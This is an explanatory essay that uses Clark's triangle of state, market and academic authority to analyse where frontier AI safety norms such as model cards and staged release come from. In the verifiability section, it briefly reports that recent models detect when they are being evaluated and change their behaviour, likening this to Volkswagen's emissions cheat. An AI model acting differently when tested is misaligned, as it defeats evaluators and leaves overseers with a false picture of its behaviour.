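# States, markets and researcher communities as rival sources of frontier AI safety norms

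## Burton Clark's triangle of state, market and academic authority

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems try to prevent harm by testing new systems for dangerous abilities before release, publishing accounts of the tests, and writing down in advance what they will do if a test comes out badly. Many of these practices began without a legal requirement. Researchers proposed some and officials asked for others, while customers, insurers and the fear of lawsuits have also pushed companies to adopt them. The question is which of these sources (governments, markets or communities of researchers) has produced safety practices that last when they become burdensome and that people outside the companies can check.

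A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A safety norm is a practice meant to reduce harm from AI that people expect developers to follow, whether or not a law requires it. Some norms take the form of documents. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. A system card is a report, published with a model, on the model's abilities, its limits and the safety tests behind its release. An outside evaluator is a body separate from the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims.

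In *The Higher Education System* (1983), the American sociologist Burton Clark studied a similar question about universities. Universities do expert work that outsiders can hardly judge, often with public money, and professors answer to colleagues in their own discipline at least as much as to the head of the university. Something still has to coordinate hundreds of these institutions as a national system. Clark compared how far universities in different countries took their direction from the state, the market or academics themselves. AI companies face rough counterparts of all three forces, with researchers in the place of professors.

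### Coordination beyond the organisation chart

Clark set out the problem four years before the book, in the article *The Many Pathways of Academic Coordination*. He complained that too much of the existing literature treated coordination as a matter of formal plans and hierarchy, as if tracing the lines of command from the ministry down to the lecture room could explain it completely.

An organisation chart can show who holds formal authority but miss influence running the other way. Brennan (2010), in *Burton Clark's The Higher Education System*, recalls Clark's example of many central and eastern European countries, where senior professors from the university in the capital "infiltrated" the state authority formally above them. In Bulgaria, professors were running the ministry that formally governed their university. Brennan describes a dinner in Sofia with the deputy minister for higher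 education and her two immediate predecessors, where the main topic was how hard it was to do the deputy minister's job while keeping up one's teaching and research at Sofia University.

Clark's article distinguished four pathways of coordination. Bureaucratic coordination works through officials and rules, as when a ministry sets the conditions for admission. Political coordination works through parties, legislators and organised interests, who bargain over what universities should do. Professional coordination rests on the expertise of academics, who decide, for instance, whom to appoint to a chair. Market coordination needs no central decision, because it results from students choosing among universities and universities competing for students and staff.

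In the book, Clark reduced the four forms of coordination to three. He combined officials and politicians under *state authority* and kept the *market* as it was. He called professional coordination at the national level *academic oligarchy*, meaning the system-wide influence of senior academics. He drew the three as the corners of a triangle and placed countries inside it.

The corners are ideal types in the sense of the German sociologist Max Weber, deliberately pure cases used as a yardstick for real and messier ones. Hardly any country sits at a corner. A position inside the triangle can be read as three shares of a whole, so that *s* + *m* + *a* = 1, where *s*, *m* and *a* are the weights of the state, the market and the academics. A country at the state corner has *s* = 1, and a country in the exact centre has a third of each. Clark attached no such numbers to any country, but the triangle's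 shape implies that one force can gain weight only if another loses some, a consequence that critics later took up.

Clark also thought of the forces as groups of people with something to gain. Brennan quotes the book: "He who says academic organisation says interest groups". A country's place in the triangle shows how bargaining and open conflict among those groups had turned out when the triangle was drawn.

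### Where Clark put the countries

In Clark's triangle, the Soviet Union represented coordination by the state, the United States coordination by the market, and Italy self-rule by academics. Clark described the traditional German system as a mix of self-rule by professors and regulation by the state.

*Policy models and policy instruments in higher education* (van Vught, 1995) treats France's state-coordinated system as a clear example of centralised bureaucratic control. In such systems, the national ministry regulates enrolment, curriculum content, examinations and university appointments, and the state often awards degrees itself to keep them standard across the country. Governments also use these systems to supply the professional workers they expect the civil service and the economy to need.

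American universities grew up under different conditions. Labaree (2010), in *Understanding the Rise of American Higher Education*, cites figures from the sociologist Martin Trow. The colonies had nine colleges before the Revolution, when England had two, and there were about 250 by the Civil War. In 1880 Ohio alone had 37 colleges and England had four. No ministry planned the American colleges, which held state charters but got only modest state money. They relied on money they could attract, at first mostly tuition and later also gifts, research grants and patents. At the end of the twentieth century, public institutions still took only about 36 per cent of their income from state appropriations. Tuition supplied 19 per cent of revenue at public institutions and 28 per cent at private ones, whereas most universities in northern Europe could not charge fees until the 1990s.

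That dependence on paying students affects who governs the university. A board of laypeople appoints the president, who is remarkably powerful by European standards, and professors have more power only at higher-status universities. Labaree calls American universities "easy to influence but hard to control".

Germany shows why Clark placed university systems within a triangle instead of sorting them into three categories. The state funded and regulated the universities, while senior professors, each holding a chair, jointly ran the faculties under a constitutional guarantee of the freedom to teach and to learn. Van Vught, following Clark, describes power in continental European systems as strong at the top and bottom but weak in the middle, at the level of the university's own administration. Officials and professors often bypassed that administration when they made decisions for the whole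 system.

Lazzeretti and Tavoletti (2006), in *Governance Shifts in Higher Education*, point out that Clark gives no clear criteria for locating a country inside the triangle. Their own summary of the scheme puts Germany next to Italy, under the rule of academics, although Clark's account of Germany gives the state a large role. If careful readers can disagree about one of the standard examples, the triangle can't be used to measure a country's position. It is more useful as a prompt to look for all three forces in a system before deciding that one of them explains it. Lazzeretti and Tavoletti think the triangle survived for roughly that reason, since it is simple and picks out the forces that matter.

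### How professors can steer a whole system

Academic authority can seem out of place in the triangle, because states can pass laws and customers can take their money elsewhere, while even an eminent professor controls a department at most.

Britain best shows how academics can coordinate a higher education system. In Clark's account, they did so through two bodies. As the government took over most of the funding of British universities, it let the University Grants Committee, where senior professors made the decisions, divide the money. The Council for National Academic Awards granted degrees to students at colleges that could not award their own. Neither body needed to give orders, because a university that wanted a larger grant, or a college that wanted its courses to lead to a degree, had to meet a committee of academics' standards for good work.

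Professors also gain influence by controlling careers within their faculties, as chair holders do. Each discipline spans every university in a country, so a few dozen senior people who agree on what counts as competent work can determine practice at universities none of them runs. Some professors take posts in the ministry, as in Sofia. Professors' influence also tends to grow where a rival force is weak, as the bureaucracy was in Italy and the market was in Germany.

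Academic authority of this sort lasts only while others tolerate it. During the 1980s Margaret Thatcher's government cut the higher education budget and abolished the University Grants Committee, and the Council for National Academic Awards closed a few years later. Brennan notes that the bodies that replaced them drew their authority from the state and from university management. British professors kept their expertise but lost the government-granted committee seats that had let them use it to make decisions about other people's money and degrees.

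### Repairs to the triangle

Later scholars kept Clark's question and rebuilt the diagram, usually because governments had started doing something that it could not show.

Van Vught objected, in effect, that "state authority" lumps together very different ways of governing. Under van Vught's *state control model*, a government assumes that it can know the system well enough to plan it, and it regulates in detail. Under the *state supervising model*, it accepts that its knowledge is poor, leaves decisions to the universities, watches a few indicators such as academic quality, and changes the rules when results drift out of an acceptable range. In an example van Vught borrows from the management theorist Stafford Beer, a manager who must make sure that team A beats team B could join the match himself, but half the players would try to stop him, so it would be cleverer to change the rules of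 the game.

Van Vught classes France as a control system, and the United States and traditional Britain as supervising ones. He suggests that Thatcher's reforms, which the government presented as a kind of privatisation, had actually moved Britain towards state control, with performance indicators and a businesslike hierarchy inside universities. The distinction between control and supervision is useful, but van Vught gives the market no axis of its own, because he holds that universities operate only in "quasi-markets" where the state always has some part. His scheme is therefore mostly a scale of how governments behave.

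The political scientist Dietmar Braun, working partly with François-Xavier Merrien, wanted to account for new public management, a wave of public-sector reform. Governments gave up detailed rules and instead set targets, measured results and strengthened managers. A ministry that swaps rules for targets hardly moves in Clark's triangle, because it loosens one kind of control while tightening another. Braun therefore split control into two dimensions and added a third, making a cube. In Lazzeretti and Tavoletti's account, *substantive* control concerns what universities are to achieve, and a government exercises it through goals, rankings and financial incentives. *Procedural* control concerns how universities go about it, and is exercised through detailed regulation and strict supervision. The third dimension is whether policy is guided by a *cultural* belief that universities exist to preserve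 and extend knowledge, or a *service* belief that they exist to serve the economy and society.

Two settings on each of three dimensions give eight combinations. Lazzeretti and Tavoletti find four of them common enough to name.

| Model | Control over goals | Control over procedure | Belief about universities | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collegium | Loose | Loose | Cultural | Oxford and Cambridge; early Paris and Bologna |
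| Bureaucratic-oligarchic | Loose | Tight | Cultural | Italy, Germany |
| Market | Loose | Loose | Service | United States |
| New managerialism | Tight | Loose | Service | Modern United Kingdom, Netherlands |

The rows for the collegium and the market differ only in the belief column. Oxford and an American state university look equally free to a ministry, but Oxford, in the English tradition, answers to its own scholars, while the American university answers to outside groups such as the local community and its trustees.

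Braun's cube still describes governments more fully than the people who run universities, and the most damaging criticism of the original triangle is that it leaves those people out. Brennan objects that the academic corner covers both universities governed by a strong head and administration and universities governed by their professors, although daily life in the two is nothing alike. Brennan thinks most recent changes in university governance concern the balance between university leaders and professors. The text of Clark's 1983 book does distinguish the authority of trustees and a university's own administrators from that of professors, but the distinction is missing from his diagram, which is what most people remember.

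A Dutch law of 1997 shifted a large amount of power from professors to deans, a change that would not show on a diagram with one corner for everyone inside the university. Before the law, an elected university council that included academics, other staff and students approved budgets and strategy. The law made the council advisory and strengthened the executive board, which was now appointed by a new supervisory board chosen by the minister. The executive board picked the deans, who took charge of staff, research programmes and teaching. Lazzeretti and Tavoletti conclude that the reform gave the government more control over goals and universities more freedom over procedure. Within the universities, it was managers who gained that freedom.

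Clark also came to share this view. *Creating Entrepreneurial Universities* (1998) emphasised a "strengthened steering core", a leadership able to manage the whole institution, and Clark added the organisation itself to the original three forces. Most versions of the scheme since then have included managerial authority, the power of an organisation's own leaders.

The fullest rebuilding came in 2007 from de Boer, Enders and Schimank, in *On the Way towards New Public Management?*, who used five dimensions:

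- state regulation, meaning top-down directives;
- guidance by stakeholders, who set goals or give advice, with the government often the most important among them;
- self-governance by academics;
- self-governance by managers;
- competition for money, staff and prestige.

De Boer and colleagues split state authority into two dimensions and the people inside the university into two as well. They picture the result as an audio equaliser, with a separate slider for each dimension, and used it to trace changes in England, the Netherlands, Austria and Germany from the 1980s onward. In the triangle, the shares must add up to one, so one force can gain only if another loses. Because the sliders move independently, the equaliser can show a government regulating more and encouraging competition in the same year while academics keep their influence. It can also show a system in which every force is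 weak.

Two objections apply even to the revised versions of the triangle. The French sociologist Christine Musselin pointed out in 2004 that different levels of one system may follow different principles, so a single position for a whole country can mislead even when it is right on average. The second objection is that the triangle is static. Brennan says Britain has zigzagged since 1983 away from the academic corner, toward the state and the market. One can plot this path on the triangle, but neither the triangle nor an equaliser with its sliders in new positions explains it. To learn how a force gains or loses influence, one has to follow a particular practice over time and ask who started it, who made others adopt it and who could punish those who did not.

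### A worked example: accreditation in the United States

Accreditation is the review by which American colleges vouch for one another's quality. Colleges started it themselves. States gave out charters freely in the nineteenth century, and no national ministry oversaw the resulting institutions, so a college had no official way to tell whether an applicant's school, or a transfer student's previous college, had taught much. In 1885, colleges and secondary schools in New England formed an association to deal with such problems. Ten years later, their counterparts in the Midwest founded the North Central Association, which published its first list of accredited colleges in 1913.

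In the form accreditation eventually took, a college writes a study of itself, academics and administrators from other colleges visit, and a commission that the member institutions set up decides whether to accredit it. The profession set the standards, but the penalty for failing them came largely from the market. Labaree describes the credit hour, the American unit of coursework, as a currency that lets students move between colleges. An unaccredited college could go on teaching, but its students would find it harder to get their credits accepted elsewhere.

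The federal government had little to do with this until it began paying for students in large numbers. The Servicemen's Readjustment Act of 1944, the "GI Bill", covered tuition for veterans of the Second World War and left it to the states to approve the places where they studied. Schools of very poor quality opened to collect the money. The Veterans' Readjustment Assistance Act of 1952, a similar law for veterans of the Korean War, required the US Commissioner of Education to publish a list of accrediting agencies that the Commissioner considered reliable judges of quality. State officials could then approve a course because a listed agency had accredited it, though unaccredited courses could still qualify under stricter conditions.

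The Higher Education Act of 1965 went further and included accreditation by a recognised agency in its definition of an eligible institution, with narrow exceptions. This condition became more important as federal grants and loans to students grew enormously over the following decades. Accreditation remains legally voluntary, but a college that loses it usually loses access to federal student aid, and few colleges that depend on tuition can afford that.

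Congress had made accreditation, a professional practice, close to a requirement without ever ordering a college to undergo review. Van Vught, borrowing from the political scientist Christopher Hood, sorts the instruments of government into information, treasure, authority and action. Accreditation got its force from treasure, the power to sign cheques. Van Vught also observes that governments often pay through intermediary bodies when they want to stay out of highly specialised decisions. This fits the American arrangement well, since officials evaluate the accreditors but leave the evaluation of colleges to academics. The arrangement also fits one of the recommendations Brennan lists from Clark's 1983 book, that state control of higher education works better through long-run rewards than through short-run sanctions.

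No single position in the triangle describes this arrangement. Academics write the standards, the state supplies the penalty, and much of the federal money reaches a college through the market, because students choose where to enrol. Calling the United States as a whole a "market system" is accurate enough, but it would mislead anyone asking why a particular college submits to review.

The new penalty also changed the reviewers' position. A commission could remove a weak member from its list fairly readily when the worst consequence was damage to the college's reputation. Once removal could close the college, the commission had a reason to hesitate, especially because its members came from similar institutions that would face review themselves. The government, meanwhile, had a reason to scrutinise the commissions more closely. In 1992 Congress specified by law the subjects on which a recognised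 agency must have standards, including curricula, faculty, finances and student achievement, and required most agencies whose approval opens the way to federal aid to be independent of any trade association. Congress has also limited officials' power. The Higher Education Opportunity Act of 2008 forbids the Secretary of Education to prescribe the standards by which accreditors assess student achievement, so accreditors still decide those standards.

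## Applying the triangle to frontier AI

Clark drew his triangle for universities, and no one seems to have published an attempt to apply it to AI companies. Placing actors at its corners therefore takes judgment, and a few actors fit badly. Several forces can gain influence at once, as in de Boer and colleagues' revision.

### Who stands at each corner

State authority includes legislatures, regulators, public prosecutors, and presidents or ministers who make requests of companies without legal backing. It also includes government institutes that test AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their staff do much the same work as researchers elsewhere, but their standing comes from the government that employs them.

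The case for relying on the state is that it can compel developers to comply. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) give several reasons why a developer's own interest is not enough. A frontier model could harm people who never dealt with its developer, and the damage could exceed what the developer could pay in compensation. They also think democratic governments should have a say in a technology that may transform society.

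American drug law shows what state compulsion can add to professional expertise. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes that the government approve frontier models before sale as it does drugs and aircraft, describes the case of Elixir Sulfanilamide. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling this liquid form of a common drug for throat infections after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. When patients died, an American Medical Association laboratory tested the elixir and found a poison used in antifreeze. More than 100 people died in all. The association had no power to make manufacturers look for the poison before selling the drug. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it.

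Officials need expertise to know which evidence to demand. Schuett and colleagues contrast AI with nuclear power, where regulators began with more expertise than industry because the US military had developed the technology. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), one person's count based largely on staff pages and LinkedIn, lists about 75 people at the British institute, 50 at the European Union's AI Office and 10 at the American institute. Governments may also lack the will to demand evidence. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written while the European Union was still drafting its AI law, describes most states as more worried about regulating too much than too little, because they fear driving innovation abroad.

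The market corner holds customers, rivals, insurers, investors and people who sue. Litigants are an awkward fit because courts are part of the state, but they belong here when a private person brings the case and the company treats possible damages as a cost of doing business. A lawsuit by a state's attorney general counts as state authority.

Markets can reward a good practice without anyone having to identify it in advance. A bank that will only buy a model with evidence of its security gives developers a reason to produce that evidence, and an insurer can charge careless developers more. Developers can try different methods and drop the ones that fail. But customers will pay much less to protect strangers than to protect themselves. Schuett and colleagues expect developers to underinvest in safety if left to market incentives, especially if they believe the winner of the race will take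 everything. The threat of a lawsuit also deters a company less once the possible damage exceeds what the company owns.

Professional authority is the influence that researchers hold through expertise and reputation. University researchers, staff at outside evaluators such as the non-profit METR and Apollo Research, and researchers inside the companies all have it. Legislators and insurers can't refer to a measurement of a dangerous capability until someone knows how to make it, and these researchers have that knowledge. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, which in effect means the developers' technical staff.

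Researchers can persuade but rarely compel, and many depend on the companies they would need to restrain. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2021 the US government gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and that Google spent as much on its AI laboratory DeepMind alone. It also finds evidence that industry's dominance has already affected which questions safety researchers study.

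*The Tragedy of AI Governance* argues that the actors with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa. Schuett and colleagues respond with a plan that combines the forces. The law would at first state broad principles, and developers would work out how to meet them while regulators and third parties watched closely. The law would become more specific as knowledge grew. They concede that this plan depends on their assumptions. Anyone who doubts that developers are the best source of safety practices has reason to want detailed rules sooner.

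### Researchers as employees

Clark's professors drew salaries too, but their discipline judged their work and many could not easily be dismissed. Most AI researchers are in a weaker position. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US Census employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. The share in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019. The paper counts everyone outside universities as industry, including people at non-profits and government laboratories, so the companies' share was lower. The series also stops before the boom that followed ChatGPT.

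Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has more recent figures on the first jobs of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada. Of those who went into industry, academia or government in 2024, 65 per cent chose industry, down from 77 per cent in 2022, and 2 per cent, or nine people, chose government. Industry's share fell because academia's intake rose from 79 to 145 while industry's barely changed, from 280 to 288. The drain from universities has eased, at least at this career stage.

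Academics still write most AI papers (68 per cent in 2024, against industry's 11 per cent), but they build hardly any frontier systems now. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 in Stanford HAI's data, companies built 87 and universities built one. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code, and the most capable models tend to be the least open. An academic can therefore propose a norm and argue for it successfully in print, but has no way to see whether a developer follows it.

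Academic success can also move researchers into industry. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared authors whose papers a leading conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm by two to six percentage points over the next one to three years. Pay is an obvious attraction. Akcigit and colleagues put the earnings of the top 1 per cent in industry at $1.94 million in 2021, against $392,000 in academia. Researchers who left academia for good went on to publish 65 per cent fewer papers a year. The move brings them closer to frontier models, but by publishing less they lose much of their public influence on researchers elsewhere.

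Safety research may be less concentrated in companies than AI research in general. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts about 600 people in technical safety work, 85 of them at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These are rough guesses, though, and several readers thought the company numbers were too low. One put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, compared with 30 in the analysis.

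AI researchers also need no licence to practise, so no professional body can stop them from training the next model the way a medical board can bar a doctor from treating patients. Even the approval scheme in *Certified Safe* would license companies' models, not individual researchers. Researchers can criticise a colleague, reject a paper, refuse a job or resign. A tenured professor can criticise the university's decisions and keep the post, but a company researcher who criticises the employer's safety tests risks losing both the job and access to the models.

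Company researchers have leverage because they are scarce. An employer that pays a researcher nearly $2 million a year has a reason to listen to them, since they could leave for a rival. In such cases the labour market enforces standards that researchers set.

### Company leaders as a fourth force

Executives decide when to release a model, though researchers can recommend a delay. This is managerial authority, the force that later scholars added to Clark's scheme, and at AI companies it can be strong enough to resist investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally weigh shareholders' interests against its stated public purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty could lead some investors to value the shares less.

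Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are neither employees nor investors and can elect most of the seven directors. Before the company's stock-market listing, The Information reported that it was preparing to give its founders shares with extra votes, which could protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. This protection would help leaders as much in dropping an expensive safety policy as in keeping one.

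Many of these leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were researchers first, so one person can hold two kinds of authority, as did the Bulgarian professors who ran their own ministry. Amodei exercises professional authority when his arguments persuade scientists at another company, and managerial authority when he gives his own staff an instruction.

### Four questions for every norm

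Because the forces mix in this way, each norm needs tracing separately, with the same four questions:

1. Who first formulated it?
2. Who first practised it?
3. What made others follow?
4. Who can punish a breach?

The answers often point to different corners, as they do for American accreditation.

Political scientists call this approach structured, focused comparison. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses it to rate six ways of overseeing AI, from court rulings on sentencing software to frontier developers' voluntary commitments. Using the same questions for every case makes it harder to choose questions that favour a preferred answer. The ratings still depend on judgment, and Rost warns that another analyst could rate borderline cases differently.

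Dates are the first evidence to collect. If a company adopted a practice a year before a law required it, an existing legal requirement cannot explain the decision, although the company may have expected the law. Company statements need more care, because developers would usually rather cite their principles than legal pressure. An admission that a customer or regulator forced a change is stronger evidence than a declaration of values.

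Differences in a developer's behaviour between jurisdictions can help show which source of norms it is responding to. If a developer does something in the European Union that it does not do in the United States, with the same models and the same rivals, European law is the likely cause. This comparison fails when a company finds it cheaper to run one policy everywhere, because the law may then have changed the company's behaviour worldwide and left no difference to observe.

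The third question often has no single answer. There are few frontier developers, and they hire from one another and deal with many of the same officials and customers. A research paper, a request from a minister and a rival's announcement may all arrive within a few months, and any of them might have been enough to spread the norm. Rost runs into a similar problem. The voluntary commitments govern some of the most capable AI and are also the weakest institution in the sample, so six cases cannot show whether capability or poor design explains the strain on oversight. Dates and jurisdictions can rule out some causes of a norm's spread, but several may remain.

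### Durability and verifiability

Durability is how well a norm survives pressure. Age is a poor measure of it, since a norm may be old only because nobody has had a reason to break it. Three events put a norm under strain. Keeping it may start to hurt those who follow it, for instance by delaying a valuable product. A rival may abandon it and gain customers. Or a new government may come to power with no interest in what its predecessor asked for, as British academics discovered under Thatcher. Until one of these happens, a norm's durability is unknown. A developer that rewrites its promise to ask less of itself has weakened the norm, even if the document keeps its title.

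Verifiability is how far someone outside the company can establish that it followed the norm. There are four steps, and a norm that fails at one cannot make up for it at the next:

1. The promise is specific enough to break.
2. The company's conduct leaves a record.
3. An outsider can see the record.
4. The outsider can publish what it shows without the company's consent.

Schuett and colleagues illustrate the first step with speed limits. A speed camera can check whether a driver exceeded 70 miles an hour, but whether someone drove "at a reasonable speed" is open to argument. A duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release is likewise easier to check than a duty to make it "safe and secure". However, people may comply with a precise rule while defeating its purpose. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests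 and cut pollution only during them.

AI models can do something similar without being programmed to. Rost notes that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. A developer could therefore run every promised test and open all its records, and outsiders might still get a false picture of the model. The four steps show whether the developer kept its promise, but not whether the promise made anyone safer.

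They also fall short of full accountability. Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, sets three conditions for it: outsiders can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences. The US Food and Drug Administration meets all three for medical devices that use AI. It reviews evidence before sale, questions manufacturers through advisory committees, and can withdraw a product. Verifiability covers only observation, and the fourth tracing question covers consequences.

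### An invented case

Suppose that in January a university researcher proposes a thirty-day wait between the end of a model's safety tests and its release, so that outsiders have time to object. Company A adopts the wait in March. In May a legislator introduces a bill to require it. In June a large insurer offers a discount to developers that observe the wait, and in July Company B adopts it, citing a commitment to safety. In December the bill becomes law in one country, and Company C starts waiting only in that country.

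The researcher formulated the norm and Company A practised it first, unless old records show that another developer was already waiting without saying so publicly. The law explains Company C's behaviour, because C behaves differently across the border. Company B's decision is harder to explain. The insurer's discount came a month before it, but the bill was already public and the original proposal may have persuaded B's staff. The discount is the best explanation if B waits only with models that the insurer covers, but if B waits with all its models, nobody outside the company can separate the causes. Until December, only the insurer could punish a breach, by withdrawing the discount. Since then, a regulator in one country has also been able to impose a fine.

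The following spring, Company D releases a model without waiting and wins customers from A. A then cuts its wait to ten days wherever the law allows, while B still waits thirty. The norm has held where a regulator enforces it and partly failed elsewhere, and the law has not yet been through a change of government.

On verifiability, the thirty-day period is specific, and a developer's internal logs show when testing ended. Outsiders can see only the release date, so in most countries the norm fails at the third step. A regulator with the power to demand the logs could check whether thirty days had passed. Whether the public learned the result would depend on the regulator's power to publish it over the company's objection.

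## Three norms that researchers set: model cards, restraint in publishing, readable reasoning

Researchers have set three norms for AI developers without the backing of law. They asked developers to publish a description of each model, to hold back work that others could misuse, and to keep a model's written reasoning readable so that people can inspect it. Nearly every large developer now publishes some form of model description. Restraint in publishing survives mainly where it also suits a company's business, and the norm of readable reasoning has begun to weaken even at companies whose own researchers argued for it.

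### Model cards

In the late 2010s, someone who downloaded a trained model often got little more than the file. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that developers attach a one- or two-page record to each model they release, much as makers of electronic components supply a datasheet. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google.

Mitchell and colleagues worried mainly that an average can hide a failure, so they wanted results for separate groups of people, and for combinations such as older women, alongside the overall score. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and her collaborators went on to show that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, which a single accuracy figure would not have revealed.

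The proposed card had nine sections, covering the model's basic details, intended use, factors that might affect its performance, metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations and remaining caveats. One sample card described a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Another card described a model that rates how offensive a comment is. The model's first version did badly on harmless sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but its fifth did much better.

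Mitchell and colleagues asked companies to disclose little that they would mind sharing. They let developers keep proprietary training methods secret and give only minimal information about training data. They acknowledged that a model card's accuracy depends on its creator's honesty, and thought it unlikely that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones. They also recommended outside audits.

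Google published model cards for some of its products in 2019, but the idea spread furthest on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The site offers a card template and displays each model's card on its page. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (about 43 per cent) had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads.

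Many of the cards were incomplete. Liang and colleagues searched them for keywords and found a section on training in 74.3 per cent, but one on limitations in only 17.4 per cent and one on evaluation in 15.4 per cent. Just 2 per cent covered environmental impact, and software had written most of those sections. Among the hundred most downloaded models, 47 per cent of cards covered evaluation and 39 per cent covered limitations. Over time, developers became more likely to describe training and less likely to describe evaluation or limitations. They were filling in what they already knew and skipping what took extra work or might put people off.

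Liang and colleagues also tested experimentally whether a good card attracts users. One of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a poor card or none, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads of the 16 models in one batch rose by 29 per cent, while a comparison group showed no significant change. The other batch, of 26 models, did no better than the comparison group, perhaps because the weeks after the change included the Thanksgiving holiday. This is weak evidence that the market rewards good cards, but even a small reward is enough to justify 40 minutes of a developer's time.

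A model card can also protect its author. Among the top hundred models, 89 per cent of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not meant for production use.

### From model cards to system cards

The large developers made model cards longer and broadened what they cover. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card of about 60 pages, and Anthropic's card for its Claude 4 models in May 2025 ran to 120. The word "system" is used because people encounter a model together with its filters and other safeguards. The 2018 proposal focused on errors across groups of people, and the newer cards also cover tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon or would deceive its developer. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) still credits model cards, along with similar datasheets for training data, with setting the template for what developers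 disclose.

Companies have published model cards late or not at all without much consequence. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card and told TechCrunch that it would not publish one because the model was not a frontier model. Journalists and researchers complained, and British legislators later wrote to Google. At the time, nobody could do more than embarrass the companies. A few jurisdictions have since required some reports on frontier models by law.

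### What the Transparency Index found

Developers choose what their system cards cover, so even a long one can leave out what outsiders most need. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton began scoring companies against a fixed list of 100 disclosures. The list covers the resources used to build a foundation model (a large model that people can adapt to many uses), the model itself and what happens after release.

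| Edition | Companies scored | Average out of 100 | Highest score | Main source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that companies submitted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Company reports, plus the researchers' own searches for six companies |

The rise in transparency scores in 2024 shows that researchers can get developers to disclose more by ranking them and asking for information. The researchers wrote to 19 developers, and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) records that 14 submitted reports. Each of the 14 published information it had not disclosed before, on average for about 17 of the 100 items. Part of the rise came from the change in method, because in 2023 the researchers had used only information that was already public.

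The fall in scores in the latest edition, from December 2025, is harder to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rewrote the list and made several items harder to satisfy, so a company could disclose as much as before and still lose points. Some companies also disclosed less, such as AI21 Labs, which published the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

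Participation, which does not depend on how strict the scoring is, also fell. According to Stanford CRFM's public summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 per cent of the companies the researchers contacted submitted reports in 2024 and 30 per cent in 2025. The researchers contacted more companies in 2025, which exaggerates the drop. All nine companies scored in both years wrote reports in 2024, and all but Anthropic and Mistral did so again in 2025.

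The frontier developers rank in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. IBM, which scored 95, and the next two companies, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may well demand more documentation than consumers, although with only 13 companies the pattern could also reflect the priorities of a few managers. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

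Companies are most open about their models' test results and most secretive about training data, computing power and how people use the product. Even the test results are hard to check, because developers often leave out the method. None of the 13 developers adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had been trained on the answer.

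Publishing model cards is therefore a durable practice, but the contents of the cards are less durable. Anyone can see whether a developer has published a card, but checking its contents requires access to the model and often to the company's records. This is why Mitchell and colleagues did not want people to rely on cards alone.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could extend a short prompt into a plausible news story or essay. AI researchers commonly published a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that others could run the model and check the results. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news, impersonate others and write spam, so it published a small version with 124 million weights and withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion.

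OpenAI described the decision as an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security for privately warning a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Meanwhile, it shared the model with several universities so they could study how convincing its text was and how to detect it.

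The delay could work only if other people waited too. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the largest model, trained with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing from Google. Salesforce released a slightly larger language model in September. By November anyone could get a model like the one OpenAI was still withholding.

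OpenAI both proposed the norm of restraint in publishing language models and practised it first, but it had no way to make others follow. The main social penalty fell on OpenAI itself, because some academics accused it of exaggerating the danger for publicity and of abandoning open science. Much of the profession resisted the norm because researchers' professional authority rests largely on published work that others can reproduce.

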